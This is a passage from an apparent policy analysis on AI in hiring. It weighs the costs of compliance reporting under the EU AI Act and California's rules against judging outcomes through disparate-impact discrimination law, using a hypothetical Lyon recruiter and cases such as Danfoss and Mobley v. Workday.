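The gap matters a great deal because the model assumes that the Lyon firm saves €300,000 by not complying. If compliance cost only €17,500, the €50,000 offshore arrangement would lose the firm money even without enforcement, unless the foreign supplier was cheaper for other reasons. Cheaper compliance discourages evasion much as a smaller difference in tax rates between countries discourages profit shifting. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission's proposal to simplify documentation for smaller firms was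 expected to save at least €225 million a year. Delays in technical standards raise compliance costs. In the Commission's survey of companies that had signed up to prepare early for the Act, a fifth expected their costs to be at least 80% higher without standards.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, puts the cost of its rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses. A small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 at first, then $16,377 a year. The agency expects the rules to send some business to competitors outside the state.

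An earlier estimate by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) was $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency then relaxed the draft. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, the agency adopted the current "substantially replaces" threshold after commenters worried that a wider definition would cover spreadsheets. This change also makes it easier to present an AI ranking as human work.

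Reporting can be expensive even when it works well. PwC's *Second evaluation of the EU DAC* puts the yearly cost of the EU's tax reporting at about €646 million. Businesses pay €604 million of that, including about €550 million for reports on financial accounts, the kind of reporting with the best evidence behind it.

Most of the firms that would pay for AI reporting have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms reported that foreign staff assessed their applicants without AI, and 50 of those reports were false. If the three measures cost each firm €15,000 a year, close to the Californian figure, the total would be €15 million, or €300,000 for each false report, which equals what a firm saves by not complying. But 50 firms the size of the Lyon recruiter would assess five million applicants a year, so the measures would cost €3 for each applicant whose ranking was misdescribed.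 The measures would be much less worthwhile if they exposed only a few of the 50 firms, or if most of the firms were small.

### The argument for judging results

Some critics would judge decisions by their results instead of trying to prove that AI was used. *Testimony on the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021* (2022), from the American think tank ITIF, argued that civil rights law already bans discrimination by algorithm and that lawmakers should enforce and strengthen it. The Reason Foundation's *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination* makes the same point, citing a class action over a housing algorithm that was settled under existing law. Consumer law can work this way too, since a false statement to a borrower is misleading whether a clerk or a model wrote it.

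The main legal tool is disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in EU law, which does not require proof of intent. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that a neutral-looking system that hurts people with a shared protected characteristic is unlawful unless it serves an important interest that no less discriminatory design could serve.

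Suppose that 30,000 of the Lyon firm's 100,000 applicants are over 50. The contractor shortlists 1,000 of them (3.3%) and 4,000 of the 70,000 younger applicants (5.7%). This gap is almost 16 standard deviations from what chance would produce. An inspector could calculate it from files in Lyon, and the firm would then have to explain it, perhaps by showing that older applicants sought more competitive jobs. It wouldn't matter whether people or a model made the lists, and the firm that has to answer is in France.

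An American case shows that testing software for discrimination can require little access to it. In 2023, iTutorGroup, which sold English lessons to students in China, paid $365,000 to settle claims that its software rejected older applicants for tutoring jobs. One rejected applicant had reapplied with the same details but a more recent birth date, and got an interview.

Kim and Eisler go further in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, arguing that discrimination law suits algorithms better than people. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and experts can rerun it with changed inputs. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court found no common practice behind the separate choices of many managers. The court in *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, described one AI screening system as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide action proceed.

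That advantage partly depends on knowing that an algorithm was involved. American claimants must identify the practice that caused the disparity, and a contractor that presents its AI's rankings as the judgement of many recruiters would make this harder. European law is more generous to claimants. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), the CJEU held that if a pay system is opaque and a worker shows that women earn less on average across a large group, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see how the employer chose, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything can help to establish a presumption of discrimination. Both rulings indirectly penalise a firm that cannot explain its decisions.

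Enforcing a results-based law still requires information. Applicants see only their own outcome, and Kim and Eisler argue that much algorithmic discrimination never comes to light. They propose fictitious test applicants, reports of outcomes by protected group, and a right for regulators to audit total results. The Lyon firm would therefore still have to report, but it would report whom it shortlisted instead of repeating its contractor's claims. Information about protected groups is often missing, and this is a recurring obstacle in the 15 American cases that *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) examines. French employers generally may not record applicants' ethnic origin, so the test that works for age could not work directly for ethnicity.

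In the United States, the disparate impact doctrine is also losing federal support. Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action on AI Bias* describes an April 2025 order telling federal agencies to avoid using the doctrine wherever possible, and the Justice Department published a legal opinion against it in June 2026. States can still act, and Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key* describes existing protection as a patchwork that courts have weakened, and calls for Congress to pass a new disparate impact law covering AI.

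Discrimination law also doesn't cover errors that affect all groups equally. If the contractor's tool rejects good applicants because it misreads the layout of their CVs, and does so equally often for men and women of every age, the statistics show no disparity. The AI Act's duties on accuracy and human oversight would apply to that mistake, but an authority would first have to prove that a machine made it.
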